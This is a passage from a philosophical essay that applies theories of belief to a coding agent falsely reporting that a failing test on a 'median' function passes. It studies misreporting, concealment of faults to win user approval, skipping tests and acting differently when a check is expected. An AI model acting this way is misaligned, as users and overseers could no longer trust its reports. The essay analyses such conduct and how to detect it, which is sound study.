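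We deal with other dispositions in the same way, though this may sound like a refusal to answer. Schwitzgebel describes a computer that hardly ever crashes except after a print job. He might call it stable if his son wanted to play games on it, and unstable if a friend wanted to print her dissertation. Similarly, a reviewer deciding whether to ask the model to check its own code could reasonably say it knows the code fails. A user who wants to know whether the model was aware of a problem when it wrote to her could just as reasonably say it wasn't.

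In the unstable case, one might say that the model believes one thing under one wording and the opposite under the other. The philosopher Darrell Rowbottom treats some human cases this way. Schwitzgebel asks what Juliet would then believe while she is mowing the lawn and not thinking about race. The same problem arises for the agent, because nobody had asked it either question when it wrote the report. Schwitzgebel also doesn't think we should ascribe both beliefs. The dispositions that go with believing P conflict with those that go with believing not-P, so nobody can fully match both patterns.

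We can then only describe which wordings produce each answer. A user who happens to ask what is wrong with the function will get a correct judgment from the model, but she has little reason to expect the model's other answers to agree with it.

### Two objections about desire

In 1957 Roderick Chisholm raised what became a standard objection to dispositionalism. Someone who believes that it will rain is disposed to take an umbrella only if she also thinks the umbrella will keep her dry and doesn't want to get wet. We can't list what a believer will do without mentioning her other beliefs and desires, so we can't define belief purely in terms of outward behaviour. For the same reason, an agent that reports success could think the test passes, or it could expect the test to fail and want approval.

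One reply is to define all these attitudes together, a method named after Frank Ramsey. We write down how beliefs and desires jointly lead to actions, then replace the word for each attitude with "some state". A belief is whatever state fills belief's place in this account. Stalnaker also treats belief and desire as a pair, since he defines a desire as a disposition to act in ways that would bring something about if one's beliefs were true. Defining the attitudes together avoids the circle, but we then can't infer an agent's belief from one act, because we need to see enough of its behaviour to tell what it wants as well.

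Schwitzgebel never tried to reduce belief to outward behaviour. He says the dispositions hold only if all else is equal, and that unusual desires can excuse a person who doesn't show them. In the comments on his 2024 post, he concedes that he has some sympathy with the criticism that this is "too hand-wavy".

Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, think the problem is much worse. They think beliefs are stored information, which doesn't incline us to do anything in particular until it combines with other attitudes. Socrates believed that his cup contained hemlock, and he drank it. Someone who believes that it is 6.30 in the morning may go back to sleep or leap out of bed, depending on whether she has a train to catch. They compare defining a belief by its typical effects to defining the distance between two places by how long the journey takes on various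 kinds of transport.

A dispositionalist can reply that the variation is part of the pattern. Schwitzgebel gives the example of someone who thinks plaid dungarees are hideous and wears them to put off a suitor. Her choice is unusual, but it fits the belief, given her aim. A coding agent's aims are more uniform than those of people waking up at 6.30, so its beliefs about its code should have fairly predictable effects. Moore and Botterill would say that this predictability comes from the agent's job, not from the content of the belief. That may be true, but we can still use the pattern to say what the agent believes.

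Their discussion of beliefs with almost no practical effect matters more for the quick case. Believing that Napoleon died on St Helena typically disposes most people to do almost nothing except say so when they want to be informative. Moore and Botterill call this the "quiz-game version" of dispositionalism and find it lamentably thin. The model in the quick case would do very well in a quiz about its code, so if that were enough for belief, it believed that its code fails. But no other behaviour is likely to conflict with someone's answer about Napoleon, while a belief about one's own code ought to affect the report, the repairs and the decision whether to run the test. In the quick case, we see no effect on any of these.

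They also complain that "in-between" covers very different failures. Someone who can't recall an old friend's name, but could pick it out of a list, has trouble retrieving stored information. Ben may instead have an old belief or habit that overrides his new belief. The complaint also applies to our agent, since its dispositions may not reveal whether it ever worked out that its code fails. Schwitzgebel would treat that as a fact about mechanism, which a user may not need to know but anyone trying to repair the agent does.

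### Language agents with written memories

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply dispositionalism to language agents, which combine a language model with a program that stores observations and plans as text. Their main example comes from Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues (2023) built. The program fed each character's important memories into a language model, which planned the character's next day. One character began with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents, asked them what activities they would like and used their replies in its plans.

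Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the best candidate for a language agent's belief that P is a sentence with that content in its written memory, because the program gives the sentence the right effects on what the agent says and does. They distinguish narrow dispositionalism, which they attribute to Stalnaker and Marcus, from wide dispositionalism, which also requires dispositions to have conscious experiences. They conclude that, on the narrow view, language agents have beliefs. On Schwitzgebel's wide view, agents that are not conscious could still be borderline believers. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini see little reason to require consciousness, since we could plausibly know that visiting aliens had beliefs without knowing whether they were conscious.

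A coding agent's written reasoning has some of the same effects as a Smallville memory, because later passes can use it. But the Smallville program was built to consult its memories when planning, while a coding agent may not rely on a particular sentence in its reasoning. So for a dispositionalist, a written prediction of failure is good evidence of belief if the agent then acts on it. An agent that wrote no such prediction could also believe that its code fails, if it had the relevant dispositions some other way.

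### The verdict on the four cases

If the false report was an isolated exception, and the model in the computed case was otherwise disposed to answer, act and bet as if its code fails, then it believed that its code fails. It wrote down the prediction and would repeat it if asked. If it would also decline the bet and avoid relying on `median` elsewhere, the report looks like Joe's lie about the beer. If it built other functions on `median` as if nothing were wrong, it would be more like Ben, and we should call it an in-between case.

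A dispositionalist who looks at the whole pattern of dispositions should say that the model in the quick case partly believed its code fails, and that this partial belief had no visible effect on the report. This verdict is better supported than the simple claim that the model believed its code fails, which a dispositionalist would reach by looking only at answers, because it takes account of what the model did as well as what it would have said.

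In the unstable case, the model did not believe that its code fails, and it did not clearly believe that the code works either. Its report and one of its answers fit a belief that the code works, but a small change of wording reverses the answer. Its answers are too unstable to count as either belief, even if each is a sincere judgment when the model gives it.

If a model would predict that its code fails a test only after a long calculation, and it hasn't done that calculation, a dispositionalist should say that it believed, perhaps not very firmly, that its code works. Without the calculation, the model would guess that the test passes, and its plan and report fit that guess. The model does have a disposition to predict failure after calculating, but someone who already believes that a test fails can say so without a long investigation.

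## The view that readiness to form a belief is not yet a belief

In the quick case, the model can say that its test fails as soon as someone asks. The philosopher Robert Audi thinks it is often a mistake to treat this kind of readiness as a belief, or as part of one, though both representationalists and dispositionalists may be tempted to. In 1994 he distinguished dispositional beliefs from dispositions to believe, meaning a readiness to form beliefs that a person doesn't yet have. He draws the same distinction in *Rational Belief*, a later collection of essays, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

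The philosopher H. H. Price gave an example of a dispositional belief in his Gifford Lectures. His teachers had told him that Rome dates from 753 BC, and he had believed it for many years, though he seldom thought about it. He might never have considered whether Rome was more than 1,800 years old at the Battle of Hastings, but he could have worked out in a few seconds that it was. On Audi's view, he would have had only a disposition to believe this until he did the sum.

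*Faith as an Epistemic Disposition* (Byerly, 2012) uses a fragile glass to explain two terms that Audi applies to dispositions. A disposition's realization conditions are the circumstances in which it shows itself, such as a certain amount of pressure on the glass. Its constitutive manifestations are what happens in those circumstances, such as the glass shattering. They are called constitutive because they partly define the disposition, so a disposition that had nothing to do with breaking wouldn't be fragility.

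Some dispositions are defined by the beliefs that manifest them. Byerly, for example, is disposed to believe that he is seeing a black cat when he has the right sort of visual experience. Someone could have this disposition all day without ever believing that she was seeing a black cat. Byerly is also disposed to believe q when he comes to believe p and "if p then q". This second disposition is close to the quick case, where the model has what it needs to conclude that the test fails and would do so if someone raised the matter.

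A dispositional belief can guide behaviour straight away. Ryle's skater skates warily without first considering whether the ice is thin, because she already believes it is. A person who is only disposed to believe the ice is thin has to form that belief before it can guide her.

### Mary's height

William Lycan wrote that his wife Mary believed she was less than eighteen feet tall. Paterson (2018), in *Doxastic Dispositions*, points out that we can understand this in two ways. If Mary once considered whether she was over eighteen feet tall, she may have formed a belief that she now seldom thinks about. But perhaps she never considered the question, and knew only that she was under six feet tall and that six feet is less than eighteen. Paterson, following Audi, thinks she would then only be disposed to believe it.

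People credit Mary with the belief because it would explain why she answers without having to think. Audi accepts that an earlier belief is the explanation that comes to mind most readily, but denies that it is the best one. Some beliefs take so little effort that a person can form them in the time it takes to reply, so a quick answer doesn't show that the person already held the belief before the question.

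We have to guess what Mary's memory contains. We know more about the agent, because its weights contain nothing about the function it has just written. If it ever worked out that the test fails, it did so during the session, but we can't tell from a quick answer whether that was before or after it was asked.

Paterson also objects that Lycan's view would give Mary infinitely many beliefs about heights she doesn't reach. This objection seems weaker to me because, as with the planets, the number is a problem only if she has to store or form each belief separately, and dispositionalists deny that she does.

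A dispositionalist might reply that Mary already has the relevant disposition, since she would say yes if someone asked. Paterson compares her to glasses that darken in sunlight. Clear lenses are disposed to darken, but they aren't disposed to reflect light as dark lenses do until the sun changes them. In the same way, Mary is disposed to acquire the dispositions that make up the belief, but she doesn't have them yet.

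For this comparison to work, there must be some disposition that Mary lacks before the question and has after it. It is hard to think of one, because so little depends on whether she is under eighteen feet tall. Such a disposition is easier to find in the agent. Before anyone asks about the test, the agent is ready to hand over `median` and report success. Once it has answered that the function returns 3 and the test fails, it would probably offer to repair the function or correct its report. If so, the question changed what the agent was disposed to do as well as what it said.

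Paterson thinks philosophers have misapplied the distinction between occurrent and dispositional belief, and have therefore credited people with too many beliefs. We hold most of our beliefs without thinking about them, but it doesn't follow that we believe everything we would agree to if asked. Paterson's example of a belief guiding action is Katy, who knocks a glass she believes is precious off a cupboard and catches it without thinking. Nobody asked her whether the glass was precious, so no question could have produced the belief.

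An agent could do something similar. If it later needed the median of an even-length list and wrote new code to average the two middle numbers instead of calling its own function, that would be some evidence that it already took `median` to be wrong. In *Occurrent states*, Bartlett (2018) argues that occurrent states are active states, and rejects the common assumption that they are conscious ones. On that account, the model had an occurrent belief that the test fails if that belief was active while it wrote, even if the belief was not conscious and did not appear in the written reasoning.

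### Tests that create what they find

Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, credits the philosopher C. B. Martin with refuting the simple conditional analysis of dispositions. On this analysis, a thing is disposed to respond in some way if and only if it would respond in that way to the right stimulus.

Martin imagined a machine, which he called an electro-fink, connected to an electric wire. The wire is dead, but the machine makes it live as soon as a conductor touches it. Current would therefore flow if a conductor touched the wire, although the wire isn't live now. Anyone who tested the wire this way would find it live every time and wrongly conclude that it had been live before the test.

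The machine can also run in reverse, so that a live wire goes dead when a conductor touches it. Lewis notes that a fast circuit-breaker does much the same. He calls a disposition "finkish" if it would vanish when tested. The lack of a disposition can also be finkish, if the test would produce the disposition.

In another of Lewis's examples, a sorcerer watching over a fragile glass is ready to cast a spell that makes it unbreakable the moment anything strikes it. The glass wouldn't break if someone struck it, but Lewis thinks it is still fragile, because it is exactly like the other fragile glasses from the same production line. Its dispositions depend on the glass itself and the laws of nature, while its protection comes from the sorcerer.

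*On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* reports Martin's conclusion that dispositions are real properties that we can't explain away with conditionals. Lewis preferred to repair the conditional analysis. On his account, a fragile glass has some property that would combine with a blow to break it, if the glass kept the property for long enough. He calls this property the causal basis of the glass's fragility. The dead wire has no causal basis for carrying current until the machine gives it one.

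A model that would say the code fails if someone asked is unlike the dead wire, provided we mean only that it is disposed to say so. Its weights and the code in its context are there before the question, and together with the question they would cause the right answer without any outside machine. The model must first work something out, but many dispositions take time to produce their effects. Lewis mentions processes in which tiny cracks build up before something breaks. A glass can be fragile before it has any cracks, and the model can be disposed to give an answer that it has not yet worked out.

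The comparison with the wire is better if believing that the test fails takes more than a readiness to say so. Suppose it takes a prediction that is available to guide what the model reports and repairs. How Audi's distinction applies to the quick case then depends on when the model makes that prediction. If it does so only when someone asks, its answer expresses a belief it did not have a moment earlier. If it had already made the prediction, its answer expresses a belief it had before the question.

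Even if the model made the prediction earlier, we can't tell from its answer alone whether it used that prediction or worked the answer out again. Lewis describes a glass that has one causal basis for fragility but would lose it when struck and immediately gain another. The glass would break, but its breaking wouldn't manifest the fragility it had before. Likewise, a model might still have a prediction it made while writing its code, but not use it and work out the answer from scratch.

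A wrong answer doesn't prove that the model lacked the belief, either. The question "This passes, right?" could work like the reversed electro-fink, making the model abandon a prediction of failure it had already made. Schiller argues more generally in *Phenomenal Dispositions* that someone can believe p without being disposed to judge that p. If he is right, readiness to give the right answer is neither sufficient nor necessary for belief.

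It is easier to tell with a language model than with a person whether a question created a prediction or the prediction was already there. In the usual design, the hidden states for each token depend only on that token and the text before it. A question added after the report therefore leaves the report's hidden states unchanged, so it can't put a prediction into them the way the electro-fink puts current into the wire. If those states contain the prediction, the question didn't create it.

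### Asking someone what they believe

Asking someone what she believes is especially likely to produce the opinion she reports. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), the philosopher Gareth Evans considered what we do when someone asks whether we think there will be a third world war. We think about the state of the world, just as we would if asked whether there will be one, rather than search our minds for an opinion. Evans wanted to explain how people know their own minds, but his observation also shows how an interviewer can go wrong. Someone who had no opinion may form one to answer the question, and she will express it in the same words as someone who had held it for years.

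We could try to avoid this by asking the model, "When you wrote your report, did you believe that the test fails?" But the code is still in its context, and it may answer by examining the code again. If it then predicts that the test fails, it may say that it knew this all along, even though its answer rests on a prediction it has only just made.

Nishi Shah and David Velleman suggest a more careful procedure in *Doxastic Deliberation* (2005). To find out whether you already believe p, you can ask yourself whether p and notice what you are spontaneously inclined to answer. You do this without reasoning about p, because reasoning could change the state of mind you are trying to detect.

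We could require a language model to answer immediately, with no written reasoning. When deriving the failure takes a hundred steps, this would stop the model from working through them and presenting the result as a belief it already held. It wouldn't help when the derivation is quick, because the model can complete it within the passes that process the question and begin the answer. Mary's instant reply about her height has the same weakness as evidence of what she believed before she was asked.

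The wording of a question can also give the model new information. "What is wrong with this function?" implies that something is wrong with it. A model that answers correctly after this hint might have answered differently if asked only what the function returns.

### Ordinary speech and imperfect memory

We ordinarily credit people with more beliefs than Audi does, including beliefs they have never considered about the number of planets. If we stopped, we would lose a convenient way of talking about what people take for granted.

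Price gives the generous view some further support in *The Dispositional Analysis*, from the Gifford Lectures, where he counts drawing inferences from a proposition among the important manifestations of believing it. An agent that infers that its test fails may therefore be showing a belief it already had, but that belief is the one it reasons from, for example that the function returns the item at position 2. It doesn't follow that the agent already believed that its test fails.

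We are also less willing to credit someone with a belief when more depends on it. Suppose a programmer writes `median` and tells her colleague that the test passes. He then asks what the function does with four numbers, and she says, "Oh, of course, it'll fail." We would normally say that she hadn't noticed the mistake. It would be strange to say that she had believed all along that the test fails, even though it took her only a second to see it. We can credit Mary with believing she is under eighteen feet tall because the belief makes no difference to anything she does, but the programmer would have acted differently if she had already believed that her test fails.

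A more serious difficulty is that we can't always tell remembering from working something out. If someone asks how many windows your home has, you may picture each room and count. You have seen all the windows many times but may never have counted them.

Even when people remember an event, they may partly reconstruct it. In an experiment that Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer published in 1974, people watched a film of a car accident. The experimenters asked some of them how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other, and asked others the same question with "hit" instead. The film showed no broken glass, but a week later 16 of the 50 people in the "smashed into" group said they had seen some, compared with 7 of the 50 in the "hit" group.

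A memory can also survive when a person can't use it to answer a question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes people who memorise pairs of words, such as "bird" and "truck", and can't recall most of them two weeks later. If they find the forgotten pairs easier to relearn, something must have remained. A model's hidden states might similarly contain part of the derivation, such as the fact that the list has four elements, without the conclusion that the test fails.

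Audi can accept that recalling a belief often involves reconstruction. If we refused to count anything that the mind has to reconstruct, people would have far fewer beliefs than even he thinks. Whether a person has a belief depends on whether she had already settled the question and whether the result still influences her. Price settled the date of Rome's founding when he accepted what his teachers said, even if his memory has to piece it together each time. In the quick case, the model may have had only the information it needed to settle whether its test passes. Some cases will be borderline, such as a model that had worked out that the function returns 3 but had not compared this with 2.5.

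### What Audi's distinction implies about the four cases

In the **computed case**, the model believed that its code fails, provided that it accepted its own prediction and remained ready to rely on it. It had settled the question before anyone asked. We would withdraw this verdict if later passes made no use of the prediction, or if the model had changed its mind before writing the report.

On Audi's view, if the model in the **quick case** would have predicted the failure only in response to a question, it was disposed to believe that its code fails but did not yet believe it. If it had already predicted the failure when it wrote its report, and the prediction was available to guide what it wrote, it did believe that its code fails. Its reasoning, its report and its answers to every question could be exactly the same in both cases.

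The model in the unstable case had two dispositions to believe, one for each wording. This doesn't make it inconsistent, because it can be ready to form opposite beliefs in different circumstances without holding either now. Dispositionalists found it hard to say what the model believed when nobody was asking, but Audi can say that it may have had no belief about the matter. The verdict would change if the model had already predicted failure and then abandoned that prediction because of the friendly wording.

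In the case where finding the failure takes a lot of calculation, the model did not believe that its code fails, because it never did the calculation. We can reach this verdict without deciding how quick a derivation must be, since for Audi even a very quick one doesn't produce a belief until it happens.

Audi's distinction also applies to beliefs about success. A model that would say "yes, it passes" if asked may not have believed this earlier either. When it wrote "the test passes" in its report, it may have been expressing a belief it had just formed, or it may have written what such reports usually say without settling the question. As with a belief in failure, we could credit the model with a belief in success only if it had already made the prediction and that prediction could influence what it wrote.

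## The view that belief is whatever best makes sense of the behaviour

For Audi, the model in the quick case did not believe that its test fails unless it had settled the matter before anyone asked. Interpretationists don't require this. They hold that a system has whatever beliefs and desires make the best sense of what it does, assuming it is fairly rational. Unlike a dispositionalist, who compares the system with the pattern that goes with one particular belief, an interpretationist fits a whole set of beliefs and desires to its behaviour at once. The belief that the test fails belongs in that set only if it helps to explain what the model did.

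*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) explains the method with a chess computer whose opponent wants to predict its next move. She could take the physical stance and trace the electrical energy through the machine until it prints a reply, which would work in principle but take an absurd amount of labour. From the design stance, she would ignore the physics and follow the program's instructions, assuming that every part works as designed. Even in 1971, the best chess programs were too complex for their own designers to predict this way. Her best hope is the intentional stance, in which she credits the computer with goals, such as checkmate, and with information about the board, and then works out the most rational move.

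Dennett treats the choice of stance as pragmatic. The same person might take the intentional stance to play against the computer, the design stance to improve it and the physical stance to repair it. Her predictions will be the same whether she talks about the computer's beliefs or its store of information, and Dennett doesn't claim in this paper that it really has beliefs. A full interpretationist goes further and holds that having a belief just is being best interpreted as having it.

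These predictions assume that the system is rational. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, we expect it to go for the cheese, because we assume it will draw the obvious conclusion. Dennett argues that we could predict nothing if we credited a system with beliefs but not with what follows from them. Taken strictly, this would mean our agent believes that both of its programs fail, including the one that takes a hundred steps to work through. But he thinks only an ideally rational system would believe everything that follows from its beliefs. With real systems, we learn where their reasoning falls short and credit them with fewer beliefs. If we must make too many exceptions, prediction becomes cumbersome and we return to the design stance.

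This gives interpretationists a reason to treat quick and slow derivations differently. Crediting a model with a quick conclusion usually helps us predict its answers, while crediting it with the result of a hundred steps makes our predictions worse. This reason doesn't give them an exact cutoff, and Dennett doubts there is one. He compares setting a permitted level of irrationality to ruling that a chess game is legal if it contains no more than a certain number of illegal moves.

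### Behaviour alone, or the whole machine

In 1973 Donald Davidson named and described radical interpretation, the project of working out from scratch what someone believes, desires and means. As Chalmers explains, Davidson's interpreter may use only facts about behaviour. David Lewis replied a year later with a version in which the interpreter knows everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, including his brain. Lewis didn't think anyone could do this in real life, because nobody has that much information about Karl.

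We can come much closer with a language model. In what Chalmers calls computational interpretation, the interpreter knows the network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, and relevant facts about its environment. The interpreter uses these to work out the network's attitudes.

The extra evidence matters for the earlier pair of agents. Both report success on a failing test, but only the first has an active representation of the failure. Suppose they behave identically in every situation we could set up. Davidson's interpreter then has to ascribe the same beliefs to both, while Lewis's interpreter, or someone doing computational interpretation, can say that only the first believes its code fails.

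Two models that differ internally will usually behave differently in some situation, so activations can help even an interpreter who thinks only behaviour matters. If a hidden state regularly occurs before an agent avoids its tests, she can use that state to predict what the agent will do in situations nobody has tried.

Dennett was sceptical that evidence from inside a system could settle what it believes when its behaviour doesn't make sense. He thought that if we could tell from someone's brain which sentences she would agree to, we might have found her beliefs, or only what he called "assent-inducers", depending on how consistent, reasonable and true the sentences were. By this standard, a hidden state that makes the model answer "it fails" is a belief that the code fails only if the state also fits with the rest of what the model does.

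The thought log that Chalmers proposes would record the results. In his simple example, a chess program has the goal of winning and judges, with a credence (degree of belief) of 0.8, that moving its queen to f8 will win. It then adopts that move as a goal and makes it. A fuller log would also record the program's reasons for each attitude and the mechanisms responsible for it.

For our agent, we would look for a log entry about the test from before the report. Chalmers warns that a model's written reasoning, which may look like such a log because it consists of sentences, often misdescribes the model's internal processes and is likely to leave out important attitudes. A proper log of the quick case could therefore contain a prediction of failure that the model never wrote down.

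### A belief that appears nowhere in the program

The chess program that brings its queen out early, without representing that it should, is a problem for representationalists but one of the best examples for interpretationists. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, quotes Dennett's account, in which the designer of another chess program complained to him, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." This was useful to know because an opponent could usually expect to chase that queen around the board.

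We could credit a coding agent with a belief in the same way. Suppose an agent writes `median` and then keeps choosing lists of odd length for its examples and later tests. We could predict its choices by assuming it believes the function fails on lists of even length. The prediction might work even if the choices came from several unrelated habits and nothing in the model represented the fault.

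Cummins agrees that such descriptions are useful, but denies that they describe beliefs. He shows that the program's habit of bringing its queen out early could have several causes. The program might evaluate moves by its weaker pieces first and turn to the queen only when none of those moves scores well enough. If the scoring rewards aggression, few early moves will score well, and the program will reach the queen too soon. Or good opponents might regularly force the queen out, so their play would be part of the cause.

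Even if the program contained an instruction to bring the queen out early, Cummins wouldn't say that it believes it should do so, because a machine can follow an instruction without representing it, much as a rubber band stretches when pulled. He thinks a belief has to be available as a premise in reasoning and open to assessment against evidence. The program's record of where the pieces are may meet these conditions, but the instruction doesn't.

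Another of his examples, a program for finding faults in circuits, is closer to a false success report. The program checks the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. When it gets to the capacitors, its state carries the information that the power supply is fine, although its memory may contain no symbol for this. Similarly, if an agent could write "the test passes" only after a successful run, those words would carry the information that the test had passed. Our agent can write them without running anything, so a user who assumes the stricter design may credit it with a belief about the test that it doesn't have.

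An interpretationist can accept what Cummins says about mechanisms and still defend the ascription, provided it keeps predicting what the system does. We can test this by repairing `median` and showing the agent that it now handles even-length lists. If the agent had avoided those lists because it thought the function failed on them, it should start using them. If it keeps choosing odd-length lists, we have less reason to say it believed anything about the fault.

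### Three readings of the false report

As Chisholm's umbrella example showed, we can't infer what someone believes from a single act unless we also know what she wants. Dennett adds that asking her doesn't avoid the problem, because her answer is good evidence only if she wants to tell us the truth. He thinks we can escape this circularity in the long run, because people generally have the beliefs and desires that make sense in their circumstances. We therefore need to see what the agent does in several situations.

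There are at least three ways to interpret the false report about `median`:

- The agent believes that the code fails and conceals this to win the user's approval.
- It believes that the code works, as short functions of this kind usually do.
- It has no opinion, and writes "the test passes" because reports on finished tasks usually include those words.

Suppose that on every reading the agent wants to satisfy the user, and working code would satisfy the user more than broken code. We would then expect the following:

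| What the agent believes | If a fix is cheap | If running the tests is free | If someone will check the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code fails, and it conceals this | It fixes the code, because it then has nothing to conceal | It avoids the run or hides the result | It fixes the code or admits the failure |
| The code works | It leaves the code alone, because it sees nothing to fix | It is willing to run them, and a failure surprises it | It reports success as before |
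| No opinion | It leaves the code alone, because it hasn't looked for a fault | It runs them if it cares whether its report is true | It runs the tests or says that it hasn't |

If the agent leaves an easily repaired fault in place, that is evidence against concealment. It could repair `median` with one extra line, so hiding the fault would risk discovery for almost no benefit. Concealment is more plausible when a repair would take hours or when the agent can't change the faulty code. If the agent repairs the function unprompted, it had probably noticed the fault.

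If an agent can easily run all the tests but skips only the one that fails, it is probably concealing something. If it runs that test too and then looks for the cause of the failure, it probably either thought the code worked or had no opinion.

It is harder to interpret an agent that skips the test. In the earlier betting example, an agent with degree of belief *p* that the test passes could expect 5*p* − 4 points from reporting success without a run, and 0 from admitting that it hadn't run the test. If it runs the test first, it can collect the 1 point for a true success report when the test passes and admit the failure otherwise. If that admission also scores 0, it can expect *p* points. Running the test is therefore worth

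> *p* − max(0, 5*p* − 4) points.

An agent that is 95 per cent sure its code will succeed gains 0.2 points from running the test, while one that is 50 per cent sure gains 0.5. If running the test takes no effort, both should do it. If it takes effort worth 0.3 points, only the second should. If we simplify by treating having no opinion as being 50 per cent sure, skipping the test supports interpreting the agent as believing its code works. This depends on the agent caring about the stakes as much as we have assumed.

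The most useful comparison is between the agent's behaviour when it expects a check and when it doesn't. If it repairs the fault only when it expects a check, and does so without examining the code again, it was probably concealing the fault. If it reports success in the same words in both cases, it probably believes the code works, though it may write those words whatever happens. If it runs the test or adds a caveat only when it expects a check, it probably had no opinion. Telling the agent about a check may complicate the comparison by prompting it to look at the code and notice the fault for the first time.

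In the quick case, the agent's readiness to admit the failure counts against concealment, and so does its leaving a fault it could easily have repaired. Dennett observes that when someone does something unexpected, we first suppose she lacked some information, and only later question her rationality. If we do the same here, we will say the agent hadn't noticed the fault.

### Whether models are rational enough to interpret

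An interpretationist may doubt that models behave coherently enough to have beliefs. One objection is that they only produce text. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a person whose whole life took place in text could still have beliefs and desires. They also describe experiments by Mei and colleagues with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects it. One version of ChatGPT tended to make higher offers as the proposer after it had played as the responder.

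Coding agents provide stronger evidence. They divide a large task into parts, write and debug code in several files, run tests and try something else when a plan fails. They often write out a plan and follow it. It seems natural to Goldstein and Levinstein to say that these agents have beliefs about the code, a desire to meet the user's specification and an intention to carry out the plan.

Goldstein and Levinstein also give reasons for caution. The first two are that an agent gets its goals from a user's prompt and that it may start each session with no memory of earlier ones. Neither seems a serious problem for our question. Employees also get tasks from other people and still have beliefs about how those tasks are going, and a belief about `median` needs to last only a few minutes. The third reason, which they take from Raphaël Millière, is more worrying. Current training methods may give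 models shallow tendencies that vary with the prompt, so that an agent has a patchwork of competing goals. We inferred what the agent believes by assuming that it always wants to satisfy the user, and that inference is much weaker if what it wants changes with the prompt.

Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability the most serious threat to interpreting models this way, and suggest two replies. One is that each session produces a different agent with its own beliefs and desires. This could explain why a model behaves differently when writing poetry than when playing chess, but it is less convincing when only the wording of a question about the same function changes. The other is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it doesn't believe.

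Interpreters also assume that their subject ought to be coherent, which may not be true of every model. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, distinguish being irrational from being arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because she fails to meet a standard of coherence, whereas a toaster is arational because no such standard applies to it.

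Hofweber and colleagues argue that beliefs are supposed to be true. If you imagine that you are head chef at a French restaurant when you aren't, you make no mistake, but if you believe it, your belief is defective. The internal states of a model trained only to continue text are supposed to help it predict text. That text contains many contradictions, so it isn't a defect if the model's states contradict each other too. But further training can reward truthful answers. Hofweber and colleagues argue that the model's states can then acquire the function of being true, which would make them candidates for belief and make contradictions between them a defect.

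This argument depends on what internal states are for, so it isn't interpretationist. But it suggests when an interpreter may expect coherence. Suppose training rewarded an agent for code that passed its tests and for reports that readers liked. An interpreter would then have better grounds for expecting coherence in the agent's programming than in its reports. Hofweber and colleagues mention the related problem that human feedback may reward what the person giving it believes instead of what is true.

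They also propose a measure of how strongly a model believes something. We ask "Is it the case that *p*?" and add up the probabilities of all the ways in which the model might assent, which gives as(*p*), and of all the ways in which it might dissent, which gives ds(*p*). Its credence is then

> cr(*p*) = as(*p*) / (as(*p*) + ds(*p*)).

If the model has a 4 per cent chance of agreeing that the test passes, a 76 per cent chance of disagreeing and a 20 per cent chance of avoiding the question, its credence that the test passes is 0.04/0.80, or 0.05. To be coherent, its credence that the test fails should be 0.95, which we can check by asking whether the test fails.

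Hofweber and colleagues restrict this measure to beliefs that a model reveals in its answers, and say that it won't work for models that can lie. The measure therefore can't rule out concealment. It also captures the model's credence at the time someone asks, which may be later than the report we want to explain.

### When two readings fit equally well

Sometimes two readings explain an agent's behaviour equally well, because a difference in belief can make up for a difference in desire. Suppose one agent is 95 per cent sure that its test passes, and would lose 4 points by its own standards if it reported success falsely. Another is 50 per cent sure, but would lose only half a point. Running the test first would save the first agent 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 points on average, and the second 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 points. If running it takes effort worth 0.3 points, both agents will skip it and report success.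 This behaviour alone doesn't show whether an agent is confident that the test passes or cares little about making a false report.

We might decide between competing interpretations by making false reports worse for the agent. But W. V. Quine and Davidson argued that incompatible interpretations may remain even after we have applied every constraint. Interpretationists hold that an agent's beliefs are whatever the best interpretation attributes to it, so if two interpretations are equally good, there is no fact, even an undiscoverable one, about which is right.

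The 2026 conference abstract *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* applies this argument to Chalmers's proposed log. If several sets of beliefs and desires fit an agent equally well, there may be no unique sequence of attitudes to record. The log's contents would then depend partly on choices the interpreter had already made. The abstract concludes that we must either reject interpretationism or justify constraints strict enough to select one set of attitudes. This matters in practice because whether we can trust an agent seems to depend on what it believes and wants.

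The best reply is that the log can be based on much more than behaviour. Chalmers acknowledges that a state's use alone often leaves its content indeterminate, but an interpreter can also consider what information the state carries. If researchers found a state that carried information about the failure while the agent was making the false report, and altering that state changed what the agent wrote, concealment would become more plausible, even though the original outward behaviour would be the same.

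A follower of Quine could answer that different interpretations might fit these internal facts too. But we may not need a unique interpretation to answer a particular question. If all the best interpretations agree that the agent didn't believe its code fails, we can record this in the log without settling what else the agent believed.

### How an interpreter would judge the four cases

In the **computed case**, the model believed that its code fails, because its written prediction and later answers make little sense otherwise. Its report is harder to explain. A desire for approval only partly explains it, since the model could have fixed the function with one line and would admit the failure to anyone who asked. If no other motive fits, an interpreter can treat the report as a lapse in rationality and look for its cause in the model's design.

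Judging by behaviour, the model in the **quick case** did not believe that its code fails. Its actions make most sense if it thought the function worked, or had no opinion, and then noticed the fault when a question led it to check. We may be unable to tell which, but neither reading includes an earlier belief that the code fails. An interpreter who can use activations should change this verdict if she finds an active prediction of failure that influenced the model's report.

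In the **costly case**, the model believed that its code works, since this best explains its plan, its immediate guess and its report. To say that it believed the code fails, we would have to assume that it is ideally rational, and we would then wrongly predict its immediate answer.

In the unstable case, there may be no fact about what the model believed. A desire to please would lead it to find a fault for someone who asks what is wrong, agree with someone who hopes the test passes, and give the user good news in its report. It could do all this whether it believed the code fails, believed it works or had no opinion. We would learn more from choices that don't affect whether anyone is pleased, such as whether it relies on `median` in its own code. If those choices also vary with the wording of the prompt, an interpretationist who considers only behaviour should conclude that the model had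 no definite belief about the test.

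## What hidden states show about predictions nobody asked for

In the quick case, the model reported success without writing any prediction about the test. Its hidden states may still have encoded a prediction of failure. If they did, Audi, the representationalist, and the interpreter with access to activations might all change their verdicts.

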